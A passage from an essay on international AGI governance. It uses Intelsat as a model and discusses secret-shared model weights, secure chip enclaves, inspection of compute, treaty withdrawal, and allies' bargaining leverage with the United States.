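Forethought would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that no one could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key in this way in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party receives a different point elsewhere on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but any two parties can draw the line and read off the key. A version that requires six parties uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

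This part of the technology is mature. The difficulty comes after six founders have agreed, because a computer has to unlock the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then try to copy them. Computing with encrypted weights is possible in principle but far too slow for a frontier model. A more practical method is to unlock them only inside a protected part of the chip, which is supposed to be unreadable from outside. Companies already sell such chips, but they offer less protection against people with physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment attached to the memory. A government that hosted the data centre could use much better equipment and spend longer on the attack. Forethought proposes the divided weights only "if technically feasible", and for now a determined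 host could probably still copy the model.

Inspectors could make up for some of this. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips that would report how people use them. Until those devices exist, their plan would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars, outside monitored sites. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets.

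Such checks are aimed mainly at secret training, but the Dutch would also want to know what a finished model was doing. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that verifying limits on AI would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree instead to make military systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware. Allied inspectors might then know which machines to ask about, but they would still need American permission to inspect them.

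With today's methods, allies that hosted some of the hardware could probably enforce a vote on whether to train a model, but they couldn't reliably enforce one on how American agencies later used it.

### Delay, leaks and American reluctance

Votes take time, and Forethought accepts that a more bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors. One way to limit the delay is to lower the margin needed to pass a vote after sixty days, as Intelsat did, though two months is a long time in AI. For new models, allies could do their testing during the 30 days that Trump's executive order already allows for American review, and a vote at the end would add little delay. Requiring consent for retaliation could still make the threat less credible, as it does with nuclear weapons. Forethought also argues that countries that pooled their resources might have a larger lead, and so could take more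 time over decisions, but this would hold only if the American companies actually stopped training rival models outside the project.

More members also means more people who could leak or steal the technology. A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Belfield replies that the United States already shares its most sensitive intelligence with Five Eyes. A multilateral project would also be compared with companies whose security was weak when he wrote in 2024. By his account, none of them had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so a criminal gang might have been able to steal a model.

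Belfield would reassure Washington by keeping the clusters in the United States and putting American agencies in charge of their security, but this would take away much of the allies' means of enforcing a vote. Spreading the clusters across allied countries would protect allies better against the United States but give foreign spies more sites to target. Splitting the decryption keys among countries could ease this conflict, since no ally would hold a readable copy that spies could steal.

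The main obstacle is that the United States may refuse. In 2026 it wouldn't even publish its rules on early access to models, so it is very unlikely to let four founders block a deployment. Intelsat came about because the United States wanted something it could get only with other countries' participation. It now needs more from its allies than it did then, above all for chips, but AI is also far more useful to its armed forces than a telephone satellite was. Forethought admits that many of the demands allies might make are far outside what is likely today. It expects this to change if leaders come to believe that AI is about to improve extremely fast. They might then want partners to share the cost and the risk, or they might equally decide to share nothing, as Washington did for two weeks in June when one model alarmed it.

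A later president could also withdraw from whatever an earlier one had signed. Any member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice, after paying its share of existing contracts. Congress could make leaving harder, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although nobody has tested that law in court. An AI treaty could also require several years' notice. Neither measure would stop the United States from leaving an AI project with a copy of the whole model, whereas a country that left Intelsat couldn't take its share of a satellite with it.

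### Agreeing before the lead is decisive

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements to share power are possible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up its own development. It also recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries now. While nobody knows how large the American lead will become, the United States has some reason to offer allies votes as insurance, in case its companies fall behind or it needs Korean memory chips more than it expects. Once it had a decisive lead, it would not need that insurance, and allies would have less to offer in return.

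The argument would be stronger if the United States were not already well ahead of its allies, because its lead leaves it with less to insure against than they have. But it still depends on them for chips, and that dependence may not last.

Allies could lose by accepting temporary terms like Intelsat's. The Americans got a favourable Intelsat agreement within two years partly by promising to negotiate a permanent one later. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, and waiting helped the Europeans, because the permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to take the management away from COMSAT. Forethought's draft treaty copies this arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. If the American lead in AI grows in the meantime, allies' bargaining position will weaken before those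 terms are negotiated. They would do better to insist on acceptable permanent terms at the start, or at least on interim terms that last until the members agree to replace them.

An early promise can fail, as it did when Britain lost its veto over the atomic bomb. An early agreement on AI would be more likely to last if the partners acted on it immediately, for instance by building part of the training cluster in Canada and Japan while the United States still needed the extra power and chips.
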